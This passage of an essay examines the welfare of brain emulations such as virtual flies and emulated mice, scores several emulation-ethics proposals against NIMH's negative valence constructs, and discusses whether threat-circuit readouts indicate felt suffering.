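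If Eon meets its deadline with the simple neurons of the 2024 model, the route from the eye through the superior colliculus to the midbrain's escape circuits might work, so brief reactions to a looming disc are plausible. Anxiety would be harder to reproduce or test, because a simulated anxiety drug needs separate receptors to act on. Without plasticity and stress hormones, the mouse probably couldn't develop a state of sustained threat. It might not notice the loss of its sisters. As for frustrative nonreward, its synapses might encode an expectation of food, but its dopamine neurons couldn't signal that the food hadn't come.

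Engineers would want to fix all of this to make the model more accurate. Adding realistic baseline firing, for instance, should improve many predictions unrelated to welfare, but it could also make loss and frustrative nonreward possible. A laboratory therefore needs to go through the list again after each major change to the model, even if the simulated world and the experiments stay the same.

### A denial and an unease

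Few people who have studied the virtual flies think they suffer. Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He examined the demonstrations whose source code is available and found that most don't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, learned one music track and hardly uses what it sees. Other projects train such a flexible controller on top of the connectome that the connectome barely matters.

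These are good reasons to deny that the flies are playing games. They are less direct evidence that the flies aren't conscious, since a brain model could have internal states that never influence the game. The missing chemistry and the fact that most neurons are nearly silent are better grounds for thinking that today's models feel nothing, though both could change. In Wright's article, the neuroscientist Karl Friston objects more broadly that it is "a category error" to infer subjective experience from simulating a conscious system. If he is right, even a perfect mouse emulation would not by itself be cause for concern.

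The blogger Matt Webb also thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) he writes that the demonstrations bother him anyway because they lack respect. The map comes from a once-living animal, and he asks what people will do when the next one comes from a cat or a human baby. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from models like these. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, and compares them with the breeding and killing of countless living flies for research. He would like people to start practising respect and gratitude in small ways.

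For today's flies, Mineault's assessment seems about right. Webb's concern about habits doesn't depend on whether these models feel anything. Programmers are already choosing which neurons to stimulate when a virtual animal loses a game, and some of them may make the same choices for an emulated mouse. Qubit reports that someone instead felt sorry enough for the flies to build them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

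## What emulation welfare proposals cover and what they leave out

Philosophers have proposed rules for the treatment of brain emulations. Most of these proposals aim to prevent suffering of every kind, which in principle includes an emulated mouse's fear, loneliness and frustration. Whether they would protect the mouse in a laboratory depends on whether someone following them would notice these states.

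### A scoring rule

A proposal can treat each NIMH construct in one of four ways. It can name the construct and give a way to measure it, name it without a measure, cover it only through a general principle such as "prevent suffering", or leave it out. Everyday words count as naming a construct, so a proposal that mentions "bereavement" has named loss.

The scores cover three full texts, because an abstract or a news report may omit topics that the paper discusses and so can't show what the paper leaves out. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) asks who would protect emulations from their owners. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe ten ways of wronging a human emulation. The third is Access Monitor Prevent (AMP), a strategy that the same two philosophers published in 2022. Other proposals are included for their central principles but not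 scored.

### Treating the copy like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He combines this with a principle of assuming the most, under which researchers assume that an emulation may have any mental property of the original and treat it accordingly. According to BioEdge, this means that mistreating a virtual animal would be as wrong as mistreating a real one in a laboratory.

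This principle covers all five constructs without listing them. It also draws on practical knowledge of animal care. People who keep mice know that they need company and somewhere to hide, so a laboratory that copied good mouse care wouldn't start an emulation of a group-housed female alone in a cage. His concern goes beyond pain. Gizmodo reports that he wanted researchers to ensure a high quality of life for emulations, and adds that a virtual world might be too boring for them.

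The analogy between emulated and living mice is weakest where their lives differ. People who keep mice have never had to decide whether one animal may enter a bright arena for the first time 20,000 times a day, or whether they may pause its companions overnight. The analogy also permits whatever laboratories may already do to living mice. If an ethics committee would approve ten days of social defeat for a living mouse, the analogy gives no reason to refuse it for one emulation, and it doesn't settle how to count a thousand copies.

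Painkillers are the most concrete part of the proposal, and the part journalists tend to report. Emulation copies a brain's structure without requiring anyone to know what each part does. People could therefore create a digital brain capable of suffering without knowing enough to bypass its pain centres, contrary to the argument in an article carried by MacSurfer. The gap in knowledge is larger for loneliness than for pain. A perfect scan of a mouse brain in 2020 would have included the isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues described only in 2025.

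### Distress in animal research law

If an emulated mouse deserves the same treatment as a living one, it would be natural to apply the rules for laboratory animals to it. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a paper on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, describes the British rules. Experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods require licences for the project, the people who work on it and the place where they work. Applicants must weigh harms against benefits, and each establishment has its own welfare review body.

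Researchers must also follow the "three Rs". Replacement means preferring methods that don't use animals, and reduction means using fewer animals. Refinement means minimising "pain, suffering, or distress" and improving the animals' welfare, for example with painkillers and housing that suits the species. For an emulation without nociception, housing would matter most, because suitable housing for a mouse includes company and shelter.

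The three Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement) conflict when applied to emulations. Replacement favors using emulations in place of animals. But if a laboratory scans one mouse and runs 1,000 copies instead of using 20 living mice, it has reduced the number of animals from 20 to one only if the copies don't count as animals. If they do, the number has risen to 1,001. Refinement applies to the copies only if they count as animals.

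European Union Directive 2010/63 lists distress as well as pain, which would cover fear or loneliness in a living mouse. But the directive protects live animals, not software, so it would cover the source mouse up to the scan but none of the emulations made from it.

American law is an even weaker starting point. Chomanski points out that the Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the two species laboratories use most, and cites scholars who think the authorities underenforce the protections it does provide. Extending the act to emulated animals might still leave out emulated mice.

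### Who would enforce a duty of care

Chomanski calls one party vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other party, which is free to withhold it. An emulated mouse is vulnerable in this way to its laboratory, which controls its food, light and company. This is close to the triggers of loss and frustrative nonreward, which both involve going without something. But vulnerability in this sense describes the laboratory's power over the mouse rather than the mouse's own state, so a contented emulation is just as vulnerable as a neglected one.

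He asks when it is acceptable to create someone so dependent. In his thought experiment, a genie offers to let a frozen embryo grow up if a man called Balthasar agrees to control a device in the child's body that can change the child's personality and moods, or kill the child. Balthasar could accept if everyone were perfectly just, but should refuse if everyone enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions give people an incentive to behave well.

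Chomanski doubts that a central licensing body or ethics committee could adequately protect emulations, because its members are as imperfect as the scientists. He would rather let human emulations earn money and hire competing protection agencies, or move to whichever jurisdiction treats them best. An emulated mouse can't sign a contract, so he suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits this gives plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse, and that jurisdictions might attract business by narrowing what counts as abuse.

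The proposal's lack of a measure of harm would be a problem in a lawsuit. If a plaintiff complained that a laboratory had kept an emulated mouse alone for weeks, the laboratory could reply that the mouse had no nociceptors and plenty of food. The court would then have to decide whether to accept something like isolation-neuron activity as evidence of harm, and the proposal gives no guidance on that.

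A tax would have the same problem. Bradley and Saad suggest taxing a system in proportion to two things at once: how strongly it shows signs of mattering morally, and how badly its owner treats it on the assumption that it does. As a formula, this is

$$T = k \times m \times h$$

where $m$ is the strength of the signs, $h$ is the amount of mistreatment and $k$ is the tax rate. Take an emulated mouse with an $m$ of 0.5 that spends 100 hours alone. If the authorities count hours of isolation as mistreatment, the tax is $50k$. If they count only hours in pain, $h$ is 0 and the laboratory pays nothing, however long she is alone.

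### Monitoring what an emulation feels

AMP deals with measurement more directly. It covers digital systems advanced enough that they might be conscious, and allows people to create one only if they can tell what it experiences. They must then monitor its states and prevent any that have the markers of suffering.

The access comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's dancing qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). In a version of his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons with chips that do exactly the same job while she looks at a red apple. Each stage can replace up to a tenth of her brain, so the whole replacement can take as few as ten stages. If she sees green by the end, at least one stage must noticeably change what she sees.

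The surgeons could now switch back and forth across that stage. The apple would look red to her, then green, then red again, but she would keep saying nothing had changed, because the chips do whatever the neurons did. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change. So the chip brain, if it is conscious at all, probably has much the same experiences as the original.

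The argument works as well for fear as for colour. If the final brain felt terror where the original felt calm, the surgeons could make the terror come and go while she calmly described the apple. A human emulation that passes this test and is in the functional state of a frightened person is therefore probably frightened. AMP defines the markers of suffering broadly, as reports, behaviour and whatever neuroscientists learn about the brain activity involved.

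However, the argument rules out only large differences, as its two proponents accept. It may not rule out a faint, constant unease, and for the sustained threat construct, even a faint state adds up over simulated months.

The argument also depends on chips being able to perform the functions of neurons. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* discusses a companion argument by Chalmers and notes that the principle behind both is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar materials can support the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case, the surgeons could never complete the series of replacements.

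AMP as it stands forbids building an emulated mouse that might be conscious. It requires that small steps of this kind could connect the system to a normal human adult, and no such steps lead from a human to an emulated mouse. AMP leaves animals for later work, but extending the strategy to mice would weaken the argument, which relies on a rational person's ability to notice and report a change.

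AMP also rules out deleting the "pain center", because the result would no longer match a normal human. The alternative is to shield the emulation from painful stimuli or change how it processes them. Looser versions of AMP would allow changes modelled on real human conditions, such as pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it. These examples mostly concern pain.

One suggestion that covers all five constructs is for builders to shift the whole scale of feeling, so that every stimulus produces a better state than it would in a person. An emulation might then find solitude mildly pleasant and company very pleasant, and still seek company. Tomasik's argument about the zero point implies that such a shift leaves prediction errors unchanged, so a monitor based on those errors couldn't show whether it had worked.

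*The Mousing Problem* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement. This preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, claims that brain emulation turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into an empirical one. It relies on three existing experiments with genetically altered mice, and concludes that how a brain suffers depends more on how it became intelligent than on the intelligence itself. Experiments like these could show that mouse strains differ in their emotional behaviour. But an emulation would reproduce a difference only if it modelled the altered molecules or their effects on the brain, and the laboratory would still need a way to measure it.

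The preprint treats Eon's virtual fly as a turning point, although trained controllers produced much of its walking. It also coins the term "Mousing" for creating a tool that can suffer and taking no responsibility for its existence, and claims that no legal or ethical framework covers this. The claim is plausible for law but overstated for ethics. Wrongful creation is the first of the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe, and one reason they give for calling it wrong is that the company makes its emulation for its own purposes.

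### Not building emulations at all

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, wants to prevent artificial suffering from arising. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (2013), he calls one of his principles "negative synthetic phenomenology", where synthetic phenomenology means artificially created experience. He later argued for a global moratorium on creating such experience. *The problem of artificial suffering*, which summarises that argument, describes the aim as minimising the risk of an "explosion of negative phenomenology" in future machines.

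*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) restates the argument that evolution has made some states aversive, and that an animal may suffer when it can't act on its aversion. Anyone who engineers a system to have negative experiences has therefore supplied the main ingredient of suffering. An emulation of an animal brain would copy this ingredient from the animal, whether or not its builders wanted it.

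A moratorium protects against all five constructs, and against states nobody has thought of, without requiring any readouts. It also gives up whatever good emulations might do. Chomanski adds that a ban could push the work into black markets.

A moratorium also has to specify which additions to today's fly models it forbids. The current models are unlikely to have experiences, but a version with baseline firing, neuropeptides and plasticity would be harder to dismiss. Bradley and Saad also favour pausing work on more advanced emulations until there is a plan for treating them well, though they concede that this may be unrealistic. Their fallback is to ban particular designs. For emulations, such a ban could target the components that make lasting fear, loss or frustration possible.

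### Scores for the three full texts

| Work | Acute threat | Potential threat | Sustained threat | Loss | Frustrative nonreward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | General principle | General principle | General principle | General principle | Named, no measure ("goal frustration") |
| Chomanski | General principle | General principle | General principle | General principle | General principle |
| Bradley and Saad | Named, no measure ("fear") | Named, no measure ("anxiety") | Named, no measure ("stress") | Named, no measure ("bereavement") | General principle |

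None of the 15 cells contains a measure. Five name a construct, and the other ten rely on a general principle. All three works cover every construct, at least indirectly, because they address suffering or wellbeing in general.

Two of the five mentions count only on a generous reading. AMP mentions goal frustration once, as a possible side effect of making a system less likely to be conscious. The word "stress" comes from Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, a fictional human emulation they use to present their ten wrongs. Her engineers induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has unwelcome thoughts, until she stops having them. The story doesn't present stress as a state that builds up over weeks and outlasts its cause.

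Three works are too few to rank the constructs, and they mention each construct exactly once. On a strict reading, though, they leave out sustained threat and frustrative nonreward. This may be because both depend on the emulation's history. A reader can picture a frightened or bereaved emulation from one scene, but to recognize frustration they need to know what the emulation had learned to expect, and to recognize sustained threat they need to know what its last two months were like. Frustration may also be left out because it sounds minor in ordinary speech.

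Emma's story describes a case of frustration without naming it. Her engineers repeatedly let her believe she has escaped into the real world, and they erase her memory when they dislike what she does there. If freedom counts as a reward, she may never learn to stop expecting it, like an emulated mouse that staff restart from the same snapshot before every unrewarded trial.

### Is a general duty enough?

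Defenders of these proposals can fairly reply that the proposals don't need a list, because a duty to prevent suffering already covers fear without naming it. A list might even do harm by making people ignore whatever isn't on it. Bradley and Saad warn of "alien harms", which humans can neither undergo nor imagine, and no list drawn from human and animal research could include those.

The general duty is a better statement of what matters than the list, but the two would lead a laboratory to take different next steps. The earlier example of the emulated mouse that starts alone, with no nociceptors and no sisters, shows this difference.

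| Approach | What the laboratory would probably check | Would it notice that she is lonely? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual painkillers | That her pain pathways are silent | No |
| Treating her like a living mouse | Her cage, food and company | Yes, before the run starts |
| Letting others sue | Whatever a plaintiff might prove | Only if outsiders can see the data |
| AMP | Whether she could be linked to a human by small steps | She would not exist |
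| Moratorium | Whether she could be conscious | She would probably not exist |
| NIMH list | The log of missing companions, then a readout for loss | Yes, if the readout works |

In this case, treating her like a living animal works as well as using the list, and it's simpler. But suppose she has her sisters and a comfortable nest, and a lever that used to deliver food no longer works, so the staff feed her another way. Someone following good animal care practice would find nothing wrong. If her synapses are frozen, however, every press may disappoint her again, and only someone who knows to look for frustration would check what she expects from the lever.

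A reader in *Ethics of brain emulation*, an online discussion of Sandberg's paper, compares suffering to colour. On this view neither needs a definition, and researchers can instead look for the brain activity behind people's reports. This might work for human emulations, but researchers would still have to find a separate pattern for each kind of suffering. The pattern for distress at unpleasant pictures doesn't respond to physical pain, for example, so even this approach produces a list. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, instead offers a working concept meant to apply to suffering in general.

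### States that neuroscience doesn't recognise

The most serious objections to monitoring come from Bradley and Saad, two philosophers who had earlier proposed it. By 2025, they doubted that a developer could reliably prevent suffering by watching for the brain states that accompany it in humans.

The first problem is that an emulation may enter states that no human or animal has been in. The fictional company that builds Emma starts by averaging the brain scans of thousands of people, and the result is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mind is like that of someone dreaming or psychotic. She thinks clearly only after another million years or so. For much of this time, a monitor trained on normal brains would be processing activity unlike anything in its training data.

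An emulation of a single mouse's brain should start out much more like the animals researchers already study. But it can become less like them if its builders leave out a hormone or freeze synapses that would normally keep changing. A low fear score would then be weaker evidence of low fear than the same score in a living mouse.

The original AMP proposal contains a partial answer in a footnote. A laboratory could permit only states that are clearly free of suffering, instead of blocking states with known markers of it. An unfamiliar state would then be a reason to stop. This could be very disruptive. If a tenth of one-second windows contain unfamiliar activity, the monitor would interrupt the run once every ten seconds on average. Emma's early training could never get started under this rule, which may be the right result.

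Speed makes the problem worse. One later stage of Emma's training fits about ten million subjective years into just under two real years. If a single copy did all of this training, it would experience about two months in each second of real time. A state of sustained threat could begin and end before anyone could read the alarm.

### Why a developer might hide distress

The second problem, according to Bradley and Saad, is that Emma's developer has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, and only incidentally the suffering itself. Its engineers could train her to say she is happy filing taxes, which would make the self-report column useless.

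The engineers could unintentionally make a neural readout unreliable in the same way. In the story, they adjust Emma's neural parameters automatically whenever overseers flag a pattern. If a high distress score is one of those patterns, repeated adjustments will select for whatever lowers the score. The score could fall because Emma is less distressed or because the same distress now occurs in neurons that the readout doesn't cover.

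Taxes and lawsuits might not help, because penalizing developers for detected distress also gives them a reason to hide it. Bradley and Saad cite Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, among others, for the idea that a welfare officer inside the company could look out for the emulation's interests, but they doubt that this would be enough. An outside inspector would be harder to fool if the inspector used a readout that the developer had never seen and the developer had to hand over complete recordings.

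A developer might also compensate an emulation by giving it enough pleasure to outweigh its suffering. Bradley and Saad object that businesses would be tempted to skip this to save money, and that treating an emulation well later doesn't undo a wrong. Copying makes compensation harder still, because if staff delete an emulated mouse after a frightening run, they can't make it up to her by giving another copy extra food.

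The trigger log may be the hardest part of the monitoring to distort, because it records events such as an emulated mouse being left alone. Training can change how her neurons respond to being alone, but the log would still show that staff paused her sisters overnight while she kept running. An inspector can check this without interpreting any brain activity.

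## What the five constructs omit, and whether they track felt suffering

A trigger log can miss any trigger that is not on the list it was built from. None of the five constructs covers thirst, nausea, itch, breathlessness or boredom. An inspector who worked from them would find a night that an emulated mouse spent without her sisters, but could overlook a night she spent thirsty.

### Bodily distress, disgust and boredom

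*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) quotes a passage in which Panksepp describes three kinds of feeling. Some depend on bodily needs, such as hunger and thirst, some come from sensations such as taste and touch, and the rest are emotions. NIMH's constructs belong almost entirely to the emotions.

Removing nociception does little to prevent other unpleasant bodily feelings. Thirst, for example, depends partly on brain cells that sense how salty the blood is. If an emulation includes those cells but has no simulated blood, the builders must set their input, and a bad choice could leave the mouse thirsty however much she drinks. A slow simulation could cause nausea, since people often feel sick in virtual reality when the picture lags behind their movements. Removing nociception would probably remove much of itch, though, because many of the nerve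 cells that carry itch also respond to painful stimuli.

Bodily distress can also lead to fear. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, note that people can fear starvation, dehydration or freezing to death. An anxiety readout might therefore detect severe thirst in a human emulation that understood the danger, but it would probably miss the earlier discomfort.

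The 2011 workshop set aside disgust, guilt and shame, which NIMH's proceedings describe as social phenomena. Guilt and shame reappear among the behaviours listed for loss, so a monitor might classify an ashamed human emulation as bereaved. The table has no similar entry for disgust. The word "social" also fits moral disgust better than the disgust of an animal rejecting spoiled food.

Boredom may be the most common bad feeling that the five constructs omit. Metzinger ran small pilot studies in which philosophy students' phones vibrated at ten random times a day for a week. Each time, the student decided whether the moment just before was worth reliving in an afterlife made up only of chosen moments. On average, they chose 31% of the moments. When he left out the afterlife and asked whether they would like to relive the moment, the figure was 28%. He doesn't treat these students as representative,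 and a moment can be dull without being bad. But he suspects that many moments people call neutral are slightly unpleasant, with some boredom or vague worry in the background. An emulated mouse with food, sisters and no predators might still be bored because it has nothing to do, and monitoring the five constructs would not detect this.

### Two rival lists

Two well-known lists include some of what NIMH left out. David Mellor, an animal welfare scientist in New Zealand, developed the Five Domains with colleagues from the 1990s onwards. Four domains describe an animal's circumstances: nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions. The fifth covers the feelings these circumstances are likely to produce. Panksepp's list has seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain, which he wrote in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY.

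| State | Five Domains | Panksepp |
|---|---|---|
| Acute threat | Fear, panic | FEAR |
| Potential threat | Anxiety | FEAR at a lower level |
| Sustained threat | Helplessness and exhaustion come close | No system of its own |
| Loss | Loneliness | PANIC/GRIEF, for social loss only |
| Frustrative nonreward | Frustration, anger | RAGE |
| Hunger, thirst, nausea, breathlessness (not in NIMH's five) | All four | Bodily feelings, outside the seven systems |
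| Boredom (not in NIMH's five) | Boredom | Perhaps SEEKING with nothing to find |
| Lack of play (not in NIMH's five) | Part of the animal's circumstances | PLAY |

The Five Domains would add the most, but they were made for living animals, whose keepers can reasonably infer thirst from an empty water bottle. An emulated mouse may be thirsty beside a full bottle because of a wrong setting, or not thirsty beside an empty one if the builders left thirst out. The bodily rows are worth borrowing, but staff would have to check the signals that reach the brain as well as the cage.

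Panksepp's list would merge acute and potential threat, which fits the brain scans in which the amygdala and the bed nucleus responded alike to certain and uncertain threats. It would omit non-social losses such as shelter and status. His PANIC means the distress of separation, whereas the panic caused by carbon dioxide is a reaction to suffocation. RAGE adds a useful trigger, because it can be provoked by being held down as well as by a missing reward. An emulated mouse whose legs stop responding might react as if she were restrained. PLAY suggests also checking whether a young animal's companion plays back, since a scripted one that never does may be a poor substitute for a sibling.

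### Asking an emulation how it feels

A human emulation could say that it was thirsty or bored, but the existing questionnaires for the five constructs are weak. Watson, Stanton and Clark (2017), in *Self-report indicators of negative valence constructs within the research domain criteria (RDoC)*, reviewed several of the most popular ones, using their own data and earlier results. They concluded that the RDoC matrix listed many of them under the wrong construct. Some of the supposed fear scales measured anxiety or anxious arousal better than fear. They found no clear measure of frustrative nonreward, and the matrix listed no specific measure of loss or sustained threat.

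For frustrative nonreward, NIMH's 2011 table lists only questionnaires about aggression. One of them covers "proactive" aggression, which people use to get something they want and which needn't follow a missing reward. A frustrated emulation that never lost its temper would score low. A frustrated emulation without simulated arms might also score low if the questions were about hitting people.

Many questionnaires also ask how someone has felt in recent weeks, or how they usually feel. An emulation that started yesterday would have to answer mostly from the original person's memories, so a high score could reflect the original's distress rather than the emulation's. Questions about the present would be better. For frustration, staff could ask what the emulation had expected, what it got and whether it minds. They could also copy Metzinger's method and ask at random times, so that they don't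 hear only about the moments the emulation chooses to report.

### Whether threat circuits produce felt fear

A mouse can't say what it feels, so nobody can check a readout against self-report. This matters more if LeDoux and Pine are right that an active threat circuit doesn't reliably mean felt fear.

1. A threat has two kinds of effect on people: defensive responses, such as freezing and a changed heart rate, and a feeling of fear.
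2. The two can come apart.
3. If a single circuit produced both, they would not come apart in this way.
4. Different circuits therefore produce them. Mostly subcortical ones, including the amygdala, control defence, while cortical networks also used for attention and working memory produce the feeling.
5. Activity in the defensive circuits is therefore not reliable evidence of felt fear, in people or in animals.

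Most of their evidence supports the second step. People's reports of fear correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily reactions. Some patients with a damaged amygdala still feel fear, panic and pain. The amygdala and the body can respond to a threatening picture that flashes by too quickly to notice, even though the person reports no fear. The same happens in blindsight, in which damage to the visual cortex leaves patients unaware of objects on one side. LeDoux's later paper *As soon as there was life, there was danger* adds that healthy volunteers deny feeling anything about such pictures even when researchers press them.

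LeDoux and Pine also note that drugs blocking receptors for the stress hormone CRF reduce defensive behaviour in animals but have had very little clinical effect in people. This weakens the simulated-drug test for a readout, because the bereaved voles that stopped floating passively when researchers blocked these receptors may have felt no better.

The two authors claim only that we can't infer feelings from defensive responses, not that mice lack feelings. They also accept that the defensive circuits contribute to fear indirectly, for example by arousing the brain and body.

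Fanselow and his colleague Zachary Pennington first replied in a letter, *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear*. In a longer reply, *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework* (2018), they propose that a central fear generator drives behaviour, bodily reactions and feelings together. They think the amygdala is a major part of this generator but not all of it. People involved in making the NIMH list were on both sides of the disagreement, since Fanselow took part in the 2011 workshop and Pine belonged to NIMH's RDoC working group.

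Fanselow and Pennington dispute the evidence from brain damage. A patient known as S.M., whose amygdala is damaged on both sides, reported hardly any fear when researchers showed her live snakes and took her through a haunted house. In the patients who did still feel fear, the bodily reactions survived too, so these cases don't show felt fear without the bodily reactions. Some of those patients panicked after breathing carbon dioxide. Fanselow and Pennington expect this because panic depends more on the periaqueductal grey, which was intact, than on the amygdala.

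Fanselow and Pennington explain the hidden-picture results by suggesting that a weak signal from the generator may be enough to make someone sweat but not enough to make them feel afraid. This is plausible and testable. If feeling always needs the stronger signal, nobody should feel fear without any bodily or behavioural response, whereas two independent systems should sometimes produce such a case. Fanselow and Pennington know of none. They add that skin responses and heart rate follow people's fear ratings as a fear is learned, fades and returns.

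Later work supports parts of both positions. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* reports that felt fear and bodily reactions correlate, but that the amygdala and insula mostly predict the bodily reactions, while parts of the frontal cortex predict the fear ratings. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, volunteers rated their fear as a snake came closer. Higher fear went with activity in the brainstem's defence circuits, and lower fear with activity in the amygdala. This is a problem for using amygdala activity to measure fear, but it doesn't show that the brainstem produces the feeling. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026) still treats the relationship between felt fear and bodily reactions as unresolved.

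LeDoux has since gone further. According to a review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human*, he now thinks that feeling fear requires interpreting one's situation as dangerous and having the word "fear". The reviewer infers that animals and infants can't feel fear on this view, but notes that they could still feel aroused. This may matter less for welfare than it seems to, because an emulated mouse with no concept of fear could still be in an unpleasant state that it wants to end.

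### What an alarm means on each view

If Fanselow and Pennington are right, an alarm from a threat circuit is good evidence of fear, particularly when several responses change together after a known threat. They warn against relying on any single measure. A weak alarm might mean that only the body is responding.

If LeDoux and Pine are right, the alarm shows that the emulated mouse is defending itself, and staff would need a second readout, from the cortex, to learn more. Researchers could calibrate this readout in people by comparing brain activity with what they report feeling. They can't do this in mice because the feeling of fear is "ultimately inaccessible in animal models" (*A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*).

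Panksepp's view gives the alarm the most weight, because he thought that the subcortical systems themselves produce feelings. *Affect before diagnosis*, which applies his ideas to psychiatry, concedes that nobody can demonstrate this.

The two-system view allows for fear without alarms as well as alarms without fear. If staff damped the amygdala of a frightened human emulation, its heart might slow and the monitor's alarm might stop while the person stayed afraid. Anyone who accepts this view should ask the emulation whether it is still afraid before concluding that the treatment worked.

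Uncertainty about the right theory also affects every copy at once. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that an active threat circuit in an emulated mouse comes with felt fear. If alarms correctly detect an active threat circuit in 1,000 copies, the expected number of frightened mice is 300. But the true number is probably close to either 0 or 1,000, because the copies have the same kind of brain. Alarms from more copies won't reduce this uncertainty.

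### Metzinger's four conditions

The same question arises for all five constructs: what turns an active circuit into suffering? Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions.

- Consciousness: the system has experiences.
- A conscious self-model: it represents itself, and so can experience a bad state as its own.
- Negative valence: the state goes against the system's preferences, and the system wants it to end.
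- Transparency: the system can't experience the state as something its own brain has constructed, so the state seems simply real and the system can't step back from it.

By his definition, a system must meet all four conditions to suffer. He doesn't claim that meeting them is enough, but because it might be, he thinks any system that does so deserves moral consideration.

NIMH's constructs can be active when a condition for suffering is missing. The simplest case is a lack of consciousness, as in the anaesthetised rats that received an anxiety-inducing drug. Negative valence can also be missing, as when someone enjoys a horror film with a racing heart and an active amygdala. An emulated pup could likewise meet the definition of loss without minding it.

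The self-model is harder to judge. Flies stay away from food after repeated shadows, but nobody knows whether a fly represents itself as the one in danger. Metzinger would give the benefit of the doubt to any system with even a rudimentary self-model. Agarwal and Edelman use the lucid dream as an example of how transparency can fail. A dreamer who knows that the pursuer isn't real may still have a fast pulse.

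None of the readouts proposed so far measures a self-model or transparency. The study in which volunteers mostly stopped minding air puffs under ketamine may be the closest thing to an experiment on these conditions. The drug may have removed the valence, or its dissociative effect may have made the puffs seem to be happening to someone else. We can't tell from the change in the volunteers' eye closure which condition had failed.

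### Consciousness without suffering

Agarwal and Edelman, from Cornell University, try to use Metzinger's conditions to design a conscious machine that doesn't suffer. They want to keep consciousness because it may help a machine learn. They also keep the self-model and preferences, which they think a machine needs to function well. They expect that constant awareness of its own processing would slow the machine down. Their main idea is to change what the machine identifies with.

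In one version, engineers would build and train the machine to identify with awareness itself instead of a particular self, as some meditators try to do. Unpleasant states would still occur, but the machine wouldn't experience itself as their victim. Another version uses a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" evaluates the results. If the machine regarded both as parts of itself, it would see where its bad feelings came from and could watch them ease as it improved. Agarwal and Edelman admit in a footnote that this wouldn't help with goals the machine can never reach. The emulated mouse has that problem, because its synapses are frozen and its lever is broken.

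They also suggest switching the self-model off during routine work and having simple programs restore it for difficult choices or when something threatens the system. The machine would then regain its capacity to suffer when acute threat is most likely.

Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether any of this would work, and it would be harder in an emulation. A copied mouse brain comes with whatever self-model the mouse had, and nobody knows how to find and edit it. Changing it would also make the copy less faithful. Even if the change succeeded, the threat circuits could stay active and keep triggering the alarms, leaving staff with no sign that it had worked. A human emulation could report a difference. The best candidate might be a copy of an experienced meditator, but the copy would suffer if the method failed.

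### Fear that does little harm

An active construct can also come with real but minor distress. Fear is often useful, and *The risks of unconcern* argues that too little sensitivity to threat has disadvantages too. If a shadow passes and a mouse runs into her nest and settles within seconds, her defences have worked. Metzinger treats loss of control as a mark of suffering, and rats that could stop their shocks did not later become helpless. By that standard, the mouse that reaches her nest is much better off than one with nowhere to run. Brief frustration can also be useful, since pressing harder sometimes frees a stuck lever.

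The argument from usefulness is weaker for an emulation, because a simulated hawk poses no real danger and staff could remove it. Short frights can also add up. If 1,000 copies each have 20 three-second frights a day, they spend a total of 60,000 seconds afraid, or almost 17 hours. Metzinger wants to minimise the number of negative moments, and a simple count would make these frights as bad as one mouse being afraid for that long without a break. Many people would think the single mouse is far worse off, because she can't escape or recover.

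When an alarm goes off, staff should therefore check how strong the state is, how long it has lasted and whether the animal can end it. If the mouse is already back in her nest, they may only need to record the fright and count how often it happens. If she is scratching at a blocked entrance, they should open it before they study the data.
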